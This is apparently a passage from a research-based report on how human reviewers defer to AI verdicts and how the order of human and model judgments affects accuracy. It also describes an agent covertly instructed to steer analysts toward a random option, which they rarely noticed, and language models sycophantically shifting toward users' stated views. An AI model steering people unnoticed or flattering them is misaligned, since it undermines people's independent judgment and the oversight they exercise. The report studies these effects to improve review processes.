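To discover that the drug was useless, a physician had to compare treated patients with untreated ones. But the average physician in the second experiment treated 23 or 24 of the 30 patients with the favourable label, saw about 16 of them recover, and had only six or seven untreated patients for comparison. Believing the label led people to collect evidence that could hardly contradict it. In the first experiment, where the drug worked equally well for everyone, about ten fewer of the 30 patients with the unfavourable label received it, which would mean about five fewer recoveries.

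The physicians knew nothing about the AI's accuracy, so it was reasonable to believe the labels at first, and a doctor who believed them had good reason to treat the patients they favoured. Vinas and colleagues had no group without labels, and the belief that a useless drug works probably comes partly from the high recovery rate, since people tend to credit a treatment when recoveries are common. The labels do explain the gap of about 20 points between the two kinds of patient.

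### Answering when sure and deferring otherwise

These findings are in tension with an earlier, more hopeful one. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than unaided people or the model alone. They suggested that participants did well partly by cross-examining the model and asking it for specific information.

Recchia and colleagues re-examined the transcripts and found that participants who answered a question correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages about it, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages. Each extra message was associated with about 7 per cent lower odds of a correct answer, and the pattern recurred in a replication with a stronger model.

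Recchia and colleagues propose that many participants answered when they were sure and deferred to the model otherwise. A pair following this rule can outscore both the person and the model alone, even if the person never scrutinizes the model's reasoning. Suppose, for illustration, that a person knows 40 per cent of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, scoring 55 per cent alone. If the model is right 65 per cent of the time, equally often on both kinds of question, the pair scores 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.65, or 79 per cent. If the model improves to 95 per cent, the pair scores 97 per cent, so the person adds 2 points to the model's score instead of 14.

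The evidence for the rule is indirect. People may simply send more messages about harder questions, in which case long conversations would correlate with wrong answers even if the questioning helped. The rule also can't explain success on the other test that Bowman and colleagues used, which asked about long stories that participants had no time to read in full. On that test, Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of messages and accuracy. They make a stronger case that a team's outscoring the model doesn't show that its human member can catch the model's mistakes. In their own preliminary experiment, people who chatted with a model did no better than the model alone.

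### Wrong advice to physicians trained in AI

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output, which might be expected to help them resist a model's errors. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations alongside their usual resources. Half had access to the original recommendations. The other half had access to versions in which the researchers had deliberately inserted errors for three of the six cases. About 70 per cent of each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

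Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which version of the advice each participant had seen. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9 per cent and the group with flawed advice 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Even that is an average over everyone in the group, including those who never looked at the recommendations.

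Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any wrong information would have the same effect. The trial's design supports their objection. No group received the same errors from a textbook or a colleague, so the result can't show that physicians gave the advice extra credit because it came from a machine. Nor did any group work without advice, so some of the 14-point gap may reflect help from the good recommendations rather than harm from the bad ones. The trial does measure how much worse physicians did with wrong advice than with right advice from the same source. A hospital choosing a tool needs that figure whatever the psychology behind it, and the course had plainly not brought it near zero. A later trial with 72 physicians, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, took up the design of a remedy.

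### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, made the comparison that the physicians' trial lacked. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, and randomly told each teacher either that a colleague had given the mark or that an AI grader had. A list beside the exercise showed which of its five answers were correct. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and 5 was too harsh. The others saw one with only one correct answer, so the fair mark was 2 and 5 was too lenient. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

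When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark if they believed a colleague had given it, and 1.59 points if they believed an AI had. In a regression that allowed for differences between the teachers, the estimated effect of the AI label was 0.30 points, or 22 per cent of the colleague average, whereas the raw averages differ by only about 14 per cent. When the mark was too lenient, the AI label made no significant difference (1.81 points from the fair mark, against 1.93 for a colleague). The confidence interval for lenient marks is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, but a combined analysis found a significant difference between the two cases.

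These figures are relevant to the objection to the physicians' trial. The original error was 3 points, so teachers who thought a colleague had made it left nearly half of it uncorrected, even with the correct answers in front of them. The AI label added a smaller amount, and only for harsh marks. Most of the remaining error therefore had nothing to do with AI. It may not all be anchoring either, because no group marked the exercise without seeing the 5, and some teachers may weigh the answers differently from the official scheme.

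Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh mark makes an AI look competent. In their analysis, teachers' ratings of the grader's ability account for about 73 per cent of the label's effect. This explanation is less certain than the main result. Teachers gave the ratings after they had marked the exercise, so the mark may have influenced the rating. The paper also reports that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both cases, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the AI because they thought it more able.

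### Scores as anchors

Numerical scores can shift people's judgments even when they have the relevant facts and their average accuracy hardly changes. The COMPAS program, which many American state courts use in bail and sentencing decisions, predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. In early experiments, people recruited online read short profiles of real defendants and made their own predictions. Seeing the COMPAS score did not significantly change their accuracy, which was 51 per cent with the score and 54 per cent without. The experimenters then lowered the scores by three points on a ten-point scale for one group and raised them by three for another. The two groups gave the same defendants average risk ratings of 3.9 and 6.0. On average, the gap between their ratings was 57 per cent as wide as the gap between the scores they had seen.

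Rosbach and colleagues found an influence of similar size when pathology experts estimated tumour cells with an AI's help. The regression weights were 0.44 for the AI's estimate and 0.55 for the expert's own. The experts' estimates were also closer to the truth on average when they had the AI's help.

Clinical decisions often depend on a threshold, however, and the results for these were less favourable. One form of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25 per cent tumour cells. Rosbach and colleagues counted how often an expert's estimate crossed that threshold to agree with the AI. This happened in 67 of 560 AI-aided assessments. In 29, the AI was right and the expert corrected a mistake. In the other 38, about 7 per cent of all the assessments, the expert switched from the correct side of the threshold to the wrong one, though a few of these switches may be chance variation between the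 two sessions. Earlier studies in other medical fields had put the rate of harmful switches between 6 and 11 per cent.

For half of the images, a 10-second countdown put the experts under time pressure. The weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it. The experts made 19 harmful switches in each condition, but their estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points under pressure and 19 without it. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that haste makes automation bias more severe, but the shift in weight is better evidence, because the difference in error could easily be due to chance with 19 widely scattered cases on each side.

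### Influence that experts rarely mentioned

The tasks in all these experiments had a right answer. Much professional work requires choosing between defensible options, where an adviser can have a large influence without anyone making an error. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to choose, for example, whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield relative to costs.

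In KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a random draw decided which of two options the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue for that option, but to stay honest and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time. Without any influence, they would have chosen it about half the time, whatever their own preferences, because it was picked at random. On average, an option's chance of selection was therefore 72 percentage points higher when the agent supported it (86 per cent) than when the agent supported the other option (14 per cent).

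The agent influenced the analysts very strongly, but this does not show that they judged badly. Both options were reasonable, the agent gave arguments, and nobody had told the analysts that its preference was random. But their agreement is not independent support for the agent's method, and two analysts who work with the same agent may agree with each other mainly because it influenced both.

Asking reviewers for their reasons may not reveal the model's influence. KIberblick reports that only 15 per cent of the analysts' explanations mentioned the agent. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reports that in a later survey, about half of the analysts who answered rated the final recommendation as more their own idea than the AI's. Analysts may still have noticed the influence, since someone convinced by the agent's argument might give that argument as the reason without mentioning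 the agent. The researchers registered their analysis plan before most of the sample took part, but after 17 participants had started.

### What strengthens or weakens the pull

The largest of these experiments, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), varied several features of a review task at once. The researchers recruited 2,784 people online to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a suggested value and the question "Is this correct?" The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and modelled the errors on those of real language models. They measured performance on the last seven tables, where four of the suggestions were wrong.

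Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. This small extra task made them reject fewer suggestions and accept more wrong ones. Yet their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent against 66, because they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. When Beck and colleagues controlled for participants' characteristics, the difference in accuracy disappeared, but the drop in corrections remained. They suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct them, so that rejecting a suggestion takes the judge no more effort than approving it.

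Two other changes had no clear effect. Participants who first saw three wrong suggestions were no more vigilant afterwards than those who first saw three right ones, although earlier research had found that people rely more on a system if they see its strengths before its weaknesses. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants did not improve accuracy. The bonus was only £0.75, and a bonus can't help participants who don't know how to recognise the error.

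The type of error made a large difference. Participants caught 82 per cent of misspelt or invented values and about 77 per cent of values from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so participants may have missed some errors because they didn't know the rules rather than because they deferred to the suggestions. The pattern still fits the results of the experiment on law, surgery and Lojban. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise reports that people defer more as a model's output becomes harder to verify.

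Expertise reduces the model's influence, at least where it makes checking easier. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. These differences combine the harm of wrong advice with the loss of good advice. Still, the most experienced group resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced. The pathology experts with longer experience also tended to rely less on the AI. The physicians who tested an invented drug had no such advantage, because their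 medical knowledge could not help them predict which patients would respond.

Reviewers' attitudes to AI are a less reliable guide to how much a model sways them. In the experiment on emissions data, some participants had answered a survey about AI a week earlier. The more sceptical ones caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. Vinas and colleagues expected a similar pattern among physicians, but neither general attitudes to AI nor trust in the particular system predicted how often the physicians gave the drug. Goulas and colleagues found the extra deference to harsh AI marks mainly among teachers who were under 51, held higher degrees or felt confident with technology. The differences between these groups were uncertain, but they do not support choosing reviewers who are comfortable with AI as a safeguard.

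A reviewer's confidence offers little protection either. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts who felt surer of their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI, while those who felt surer of their AI-aided estimates relied on it more. Average confidence also rose when the AI was present. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that, in a classification task, participants who followed more of the AI's biased advice, and so made more errors, also tended to find its suggestions more helpful. Participants warned that the AI could make mistakes were more likely to say at the end of the task that they had detected errors (93 per cent, compared with 81.6 per cent of the others).

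### When reviewers give the model too little weight

Reviewers also reject or ignore good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians diagnostic cases and randomly assigned some of them access to a language model. Those physicians did not reason significantly better than colleagues who had only conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, and also did better than the physicians who had it. Some physicians with access may have seen a correct diagnosis and rejected it. Others may never have received one, because a physician who asks a chatbot a narrow question does not get the verdict the model would have reached on the whole case. An organisation could show the second group the model's full verdict, but it would need to change how the first group weighs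 that verdict.

According to Recchia and colleagues' summary of the meta-analysis of 106 studies that Collins cites, people working with an AI usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two, but the combination usually outperformed both when the people were better. This makes sense if people who know more than the model can recognise its mistakes and still use its good suggestions, while people who know less override it at the wrong moments. Adding human reviewers may therefore stop helping as models improve, even if the reviewers defer no more than before.

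Over-reliance and under-reliance can occur in the same group of people on the same task. Rosbach and colleagues report that their experts seemed reluctant to accept an AI estimate that contradicted their own first classification, whether or not the AI was right, even though their estimates shifted strongly towards the AI's numbers. In the experiment on emissions data, one suggestion was correct but looked wrong to anyone who did not know that companies can calculate emissions from purchased electricity in two ways. Only 21 per cent of participants handled it correctly.

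Seeing a model make mistakes can also make people distrust it too much. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who had watched an algorithm err became more averse to it, even when it outperformed humans overall. Telling reviewers about the seeded errors they missed could have the same effect. Three wrong suggestions at the start of Beck and colleagues' own task produced no such aversion, but participants received no feedback during the task, and many may not have known that the suggestions were wrong.

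## Whether the person or the model should judge first

The order of the two verdicts is one of the cheapest things to change in a review process, since it needs no better model and no extra reviewers. A model-first process runs like this:

1. The reviewer opens an item and sees the model's verdict beside it.
2. The reviewer examines the work for as long as seems necessary.
3. The reviewer records a verdict.

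In a human-first process, the model's verdict stays hidden at the start:

1. The reviewer opens the item without the model's verdict.
2. The reviewer examines the work and records a verdict, preferably with a confidence rating.
3. The software saves that verdict and reveals the model's.
4. The reviewer keeps the first verdict or changes it, and the software saves the final one separately.

Recording a verdict before seeing the model's should protect it from the model's influence, because the reviewer has nothing to copy. Someone checking the sentence about Marie Curie has to look up the 1911 prize or guess, and has no answer to confirm while searching. If the model then marks the sentence correct, a reviewer who looked up the prize has already read something that contradicts the mark. A reviewer who saw the model's verdict first might never have looked it up.

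Judging first protects only the reviewer's first verdict. In step 4, the reviewer can still give up a correct verdict for the model's wrong one, or keep a mistake after reading the model's correction. Trials of human-first review have found both errors.

Researchers use several names for model-first and human-first review. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) calls them the "one-step workflow" and the "two-step workflow". *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI as first opinion" and "AI as second opinion". *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) uses the shorter "AI-First" and "AI-Second". Older papers often call the human-first design "update". Many writers count this design as a cognitive forcing function,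 which is any device that makes people think at the moment of decision.

### The early case for human-first review

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked online workers to forecast real outcomes from short profiles. 1,156 people estimated the chance that a defendant released before trial would be rearrested or miss a court date, and 732 people estimated the chance that a borrower would default. Each person judged 40 profiles. Some never saw a statistical model's risk score, some saw it from the start, and some saw it only after making their own estimate. Three more groups saw variants of the model-first design, such as a score with an explanation.

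Each forecast's score was 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70 per cent scored 0.91 if the borrower defaulted and 0.51 if the borrower repaid. The human-first group had the best average score in both settings.

Fogliato and colleagues describe the gain from having people judge first as marginal, and they had found no difference between the two orders in a similar experiment of their own. The human-first group considered every case twice, so extra attention may explain part of its advantage. No group relied on the model more when it was more accurate, so judging first had not taught people when to trust it.

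Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, looked separately at the cases where the AI was wrong. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to choose a substitute for the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to replace in 75 per cent of the meals. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they recorded a choice first, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

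| Participants who chose the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people avoided, although they still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the figures imply that people chose correctly on about 72 per cent of the other meals when they saw the suggestion at once, and on about 67 per cent with forcing. This 5-point loss on three-quarters of the meals nearly cancelled the 19-point gain on the rest. Forcing would therefore suit a designer who wants reviewers to catch errors, but would make little difference to one who wants the most correct answers. The results pool the three designs, only one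 of which has the person judge first.

Reading the evidence before a model's account of it seems to give some of the same protection. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to rate four products on five-point scales after reading a description, and again after reading each of two further sources, an AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews. The summary shifted people's attitudes in its direction by about 0.9 points if they read it before the reviews, but by only about 0.4 points if they read it afterwards. The reviews had much the same influence in either position.

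Part of that difference is reasonable, because someone who has just read the reviews learns little new from a summary. The researchers also measured opinions, which have no right answer, and had rewritten the summaries to be uniformly positive or negative. Participants only partly noticed the summary's influence. It influenced their opinions more than the reviews did in about 28 per cent of cases, but they ranked it as more helpful in only 16 per cent.

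### First verdicts that reviewers hardly ever changed

Fogliato and colleagues tested the two orders on experts doing a task close to their daily work. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each examined 40 X-ray images of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI tool gave its confidence in each finding and put a red triangle beside those it rated at 60 per cent or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's ratings from the start, and eight saw them after recording a provisional diagnosis. The researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had marked it.

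| | Model-first | Human-first |
|---|---:|---:|
| Final diagnoses that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Findings flagged by the AI that the radiologist marked present | 71% | 65% |
| Overall accuracy (AI alone: 94%) | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy where the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |

*Only findings on which the researchers expected experts to disagree least.

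The first two rows look close because most findings were absent from most dogs, and everyone agreed on those. Human-first reviewers followed the AI less often both when it was right and when it was wrong, so the order hardly affected their overall accuracy. With so few radiologists, the 4-point difference where the AI was wrong could easily be due to chance.

The red triangles provide better evidence of anchoring. They added almost no information to the confidence figure on the screen, except where the developers had set the threshold. Yet model-first reviewers marked a finding present in 20 per cent of cases when the AI's confidence was just below the threshold (55 to 59 per cent) and in 48 per cent when it was just above (60 to 65 per cent). For human-first reviewers, the figures were 25 and 40 per cent. In a regression that adjusted for the gradual effect of rising confidence, the jump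 at the threshold was 24 percentage points for model-first reviewers and 11 for human-first reviewers.

The human-first reviewers barely used the AI. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional diagnoses, and only about 5 per cent of those the AI disagreed with. The trial therefore came close to comparing people with an AI to people without one.

Human-first reviewers were also less inclined to ask for a colleague's opinion. When they marked a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted one in 6 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent for model-first reviewers. For findings that needed urgent care, the rates were 9 and 22 per cent. These rates varied greatly among radiologists, and some never asked for a second opinion. Even so, a process probably cannot rely on human-first reviewers to refer their disagreements to someone else.

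Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished diagnosis takes effort, much like returning to a task after an interruption. They also cite research in which people who reversed a decision felt more regret, even when the reversal improved the outcome. The radiologists may also have anchored on their own first verdicts.

*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) tested that last explanation in a randomised trial without AI. In the trial, 108 computer science researchers reviewed a made-up paper with its main result in an animated chart. Half saw the working chart. The other half saw it frozen on its first frame, which showed a much weaker result, and submitted their scores. The experimenter then pretended to discover a technical fault, had them reload the page and invited them to revise their reviews. Because the fault was blamed on software,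 reviewers had no reason to mark the paper's authors down for it.

Reviewers who first saw the frozen chart raised their average overall score from 5.5 to 5.9 on a ten-point scale after the correction. Those who had seen the working chart from the start gave an average of 6.0. The remaining gap was not statistically significant, so the trial found no evidence that reviewers stuck to their first scores.

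However, that is weak evidence against anchoring, because the fault had initially lowered the overall score by only about half a point. The spread of the scores implies a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.7 points for the remaining gap, which includes both no anchoring and a complete failure to adjust. The score for the paper's evidence is more informative because the frozen chart affected it most directly. It rose from 1.9 to 2.4 on a four-point scale, matching the other group's 2.4. The 13 least confident reviewers in the frozen-chart group may have adjusted too little, but they are too few to settle the matter.

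These researchers saw that a fact had changed, while the radiologists learned only that an AI disagreed. People may readily revise a recorded verdict when they can see why it was wrong. But Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 47 per cent of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores attributed to other reviewers, so a verdict without an explanation can be enough to change people's minds if they respect its source.

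### Clinicians working with a more accurate model

Everett and colleagues tested a human-first process in which people did revise their answers. They gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour, with a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a collaborator. In the model-first group, 27 physicians entered each case into the system and saw its analysis before writing their answers. In the human-first group, 43 physicians wrote answers using ordinary medical references, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. It returned its own analysis, compared that analysis with the physician's answers, and criticized each proposed diagnosis. The physicians then had to revise or keep their answers.

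Two graders scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. Model-first physicians averaged 85 per cent. Human-first physicians averaged 75 per cent before they saw the AI, which served as the unaided baseline, and 82 per cent afterwards. Everett and colleagues report the model's own score as 90 per cent in the abstract, a median of 89.5 in the discussion and 87 in the results. The 87 per cent is the best one to compare with the physicians' averages, because the researchers report it alongside them and tested the difference. They found no significant difference between the model alone and physicians who used it.

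The 3-point advantage of the model-first order could be due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 10 points. Physicians in the model-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which are the parts of the answer that a doctor would act on. The two groups scored about the same on the evidence for and against each diagnosis.

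Physicians who judged first still gained from the AI. After they saw its analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Revision may have been easier for them than for the radiologists because they had to decide explicitly whether to change their answers, the AI gave reasons, and they could add a diagnosis to a list without declaring their first idea wrong.

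The trial may understate what a human-first process can do. Because the physicians pasted their own answers into the prompt, the model sometimes followed them, which made its opinion less independent than if it had answered first. The scores also do not show which order is better for catching the model's mistakes, since the analysis does not separate the cases that the model got wrong.

### Correct first verdicts that reviewers gave up

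Schlicker and colleagues studied what happens when a good model breaks down. Their 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students, listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. They had read that the AI was 96 per cent accurate, but it was right on 90 per cent of the first ten sounds, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten. For those last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a visual display from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

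Half of the participants saw the AI's classification before hearing each sound. The others classified each sound and rated their confidence before seeing the AI's answer. They could then listen again before classifying the sound a second time.

In the last block, when the model was failing, the human-first group's final answers were right 52 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent in the model-first group. The spread of individual scores implies a 95 per cent interval of about −2 to 27 points for the model-first group's lead, so the result does not establish that the human-first order is worse. It also does not support the idea that recording a verdict first protects people from a failing model.

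Human-first participants' first verdicts on the sounds, made before they saw the AI's answer, were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning. Every AI answer in the last block was wrong and there were only two options, so anyone who switched to the AI's answer gave up a correct one.

Their confidence in those first verdicts nevertheless fell from block to block, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants blamed themselves for the growing number of disagreements because the AI was advertised as 96 per cent accurate. At first, that would have been sound reasoning. By Bayes' rule, a physician who is right 80 per cent of the time and believes the 96 per cent figure would expect the AI to be right in about 86 per cent of their disagreements.

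The same assumptions predict that this physician will disagree with the AI on about two sounds in every ten. If the AI is always wrong, that rises to eight in ten. So many disagreements ought to cast doubt on the 96 per cent figure, but only 12.5 per cent of participants mentioned a decline in the AI's reliability without prompting, and 37.5 per cent reported one when asked directly about changes in the system. The fault was also more extreme than most real faults, and the trial can't separate the effect of the AI's errors from that of the mismatched displays.

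### Why the trials disagree

People tend to follow a model more when they see its verdict first. This should raise their accuracy when the model is more accurate than they are and lower it when the model is less accurate. The table compares four trials on that point.

| Trial | People alone | AI alone | Model-first | Human-first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Buçinca and colleagues, all meals | 42% | 75% | 56% | 57%* |
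| Fogliato and colleagues | about 90%† | 94% | 91% | 90% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 87% | 85% | 82% |
| Schlicker and colleagues, last block | above 58% | 0% | 65% | 52% |

*Average of three forcing designs.
†Inferred from the human-first group, which changed fewer than 1 per cent of its provisional diagnoses.

The two trials with experienced clinicians fit the expectation, though neither found a significant difference in overall accuracy. In the meal experiment, people should have gained by following the AI more often, but those who saw its suggestion immediately did no better, because they also accepted nearly all of its errors. The last block of the heart-sound trial showed the opposite of what was expected. Green and Chen's results also do not fit, since their model made better forecasts than the participants and the human-first group still did best.

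Some of this depends on how easily a reviewer can see an error. The AI in the meal experiment missed an ingredient that was plainly visible in the picture, so people who had looked for themselves had a fair chance of noticing. One physician in Everett and colleagues' trial caught the model describing a patient as feverish when the case gave a temperature of 99.6 °F, and the model's reply accepted the correction. A physician who hears a faint heart murmur and then reads "normal" has no such proof and can only listen again. In the X-ray trial, too, the order mattered mainly for findings that experts often dispute. Model-first reviewers accepted 73 per cent of the AI's flags on those findings and human-first reviewers accepted 64 per cent, while the gap on clearer findings was close to zero. The researchers made that comparison after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

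Reviewers' confidence probably determines how a human-first process fails. The radiologists had a median of nine years' experience in the task and kept almost every first verdict. Nearly half of the participants in the heart-sound trial had no professional experience, and they rated their skill with a stethoscope at an average of 3 out of 5. They had also read that the AI was almost always right, and they had to answer a second time on every sound, while the radiologists could move on to the next image. The trials differ in too many ways to show which of these mattered most, but designers should still expect confident experts to ignore an AI verdict that comes after their own and uncertain novices to give in to it too easily.

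### Choosing an order

The right order depends on what the process is for and on which of the two recorded verdicts it will use.

| Purpose | Order | Verdict to use |
|---|---|---|
| Best single answer, model more accurate than the reviewers | Model-first | The final verdict |
| Best single answer, reviewers more accurate than the model | Human-first | The first verdict, unless the model supplies evidence that the reviewer can check |
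| Catching the model's errors | Human-first | The first verdict |
| Watching a model whose accuracy is unknown or may change | Human-first | The first verdict, with a count of disagreements |

The modest case for model-first review in the top row rests mainly on the 8.9-point advantage on diagnoses and next steps among the physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial, who did not outscore the model working alone. An organisation in that position should also ask whether its reviewers improve the answers at all. The second row is based on the arithmetic of deferring to a weaker model. None of these trials tested it with a model that was consistently, but not absurdly, worse than its reviewers.

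To catch errors, the software should compare the reviewer's first verdict with the model's and send every mismatch to the adjudicator, even if the reviewer later changes their mind. In the invented example of 1,000 items, reviewers who deferred to the model in half of the disagreements contested 40 of its errors instead of 80. Using their saved first verdicts would still send all 80 to the adjudicator. Automatic referral also solves the problem in the X-ray trial, where reviewers who judged first disagreed with the AI more often but were less likely to consult a colleague about it.

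Saving reviewers' first verdicts is useful even if doing so doesn't improve their final ones. The record shows every helpful or harmful switch, and it can reveal a failing model before the reviewers notice. Suppose reviewers are right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent of the model's. As the model's accuracy falls through the four levels in the heart-sound trial, first verdicts would contradict it on 26, 44, 50 and finally 80 per cent of items. Someone watching that count would have reason to investigate by the second block. In the trial's last block, 58 per cent of final verdicts contradicted the AI, so final verdicts can also reveal a total collapse. They show smaller faults less clearly, because reviewers have already deferred to the model on some items. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed than a busy physician to detect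 such faults.

The extra step added an average of 57 seconds per case for human-first physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial, or 92 seconds once the researchers excluded six people who had not followed the instructions. The radiologists took about the same time in either order, but they liked the human-first process less. The human-first group found the AI useful for 17 per cent of images, compared with 36 per cent in the model-first group, although with so few people that difference may be due to chance.

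Reviewers who expect to see the model's answer soon may also enter a careless first verdict, and the form can encourage this. The radiologists' screen started with every finding marked "no" and every likelihood at 0 per cent, and about three-quarters of the likelihoods stayed at 0. Some of those zeros were firm judgements, but others may have been untouched defaults. A form that starts blank and requires an answer would at least separate the two, and errors planted in the work can show whether reviewers examined it before answering.

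## How a person's stated view sways a model reviewer

In the human-first half of the diagnosis trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians pasted their own answers into the model's prompt along with the case. To check how far those answers had shaped the model's opinion, the researchers later drew a random sample of 58 cases, 29 from each order, and counted how often all three of a physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's own list of five. This happened in 48 per cent of human-first cases and 3 per cent of model-first cases, or 14 cases and 1 case. The recommended next steps overlapped completely in 52 per cent of human-first cases and 24 per cent of model-first cases. Explicitly telling the model to disregard the physician's answers did not always stop them from influencing it.

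Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap in diagnoses, but the comparison is loose. Different physicians wrote the answers in the two groups, and those in the model-first group had already seen the model's list. One would expect them to borrow from it, so the 3 per cent is surprisingly low, and the two percentages may not measure quite the same thing. The model's list also had five places, so it could include all three of the physician's diagnoses and still rank the model's own top diagnosis first. The published analysis doesn't separate correct diagnoses from incorrect ones, so it can't show whether the model's advice got worse. A stricter test would run each case twice, with and without the physician's answers, and compare the two lists.

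### Why a model moves towards the person

A model can reasonably shift its answer somewhat toward the physicians' diagnoses, because they were real evidence about the patient. It is harder to tell whether models give such views more weight than they deserve.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) measured how advice changes a model's confidence, using questions about the latitude of cities. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, chose between two latitudes and then received advice from a fictitious second language model, whose accuracy the prompt gave as between 50 and 100 per cent. The researchers took Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options and compared each change with Bayes' rule. When the advice contradicted Gemma's first answer, its confidence in that answer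 moved about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. When the advice agreed, the change was close to correct, at 1.1 times the prescribed amount.

An adviser who is right 50 per cent of the time on two-option questions deserves no weight. But when Gemma could not see its first answer, it switched to such an adviser's answer more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above 77 per cent. For advisers with 60 and 70 per cent accuracy, the thresholds were 92 and 96 per cent, when by Bayes' rule they should have been 60 and 70. The prompt also described the adviser as trained on the same data as Gemma, so their errors would probably overlap, which would justify switching even less often.

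The adviser in this experiment was another model, so a tendency to please the user can't be the whole explanation. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human approval may make models too deferential to advice from any source. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the ones they preferred. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, this training rewards agreement.

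Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that AI assistants shifted their answers towards users' stated views across a range of writing tasks. Later research has linked this sycophancy to training but has not settled how it changes with model size. One experiment found that larger models were less sycophantic in long conversations, while earlier work had found the opposite. Sycophancy became a public issue when OpenAI returned ChatGPT to an earlier version because the newer one was too flattering.

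### The same argument as an objection and as an option

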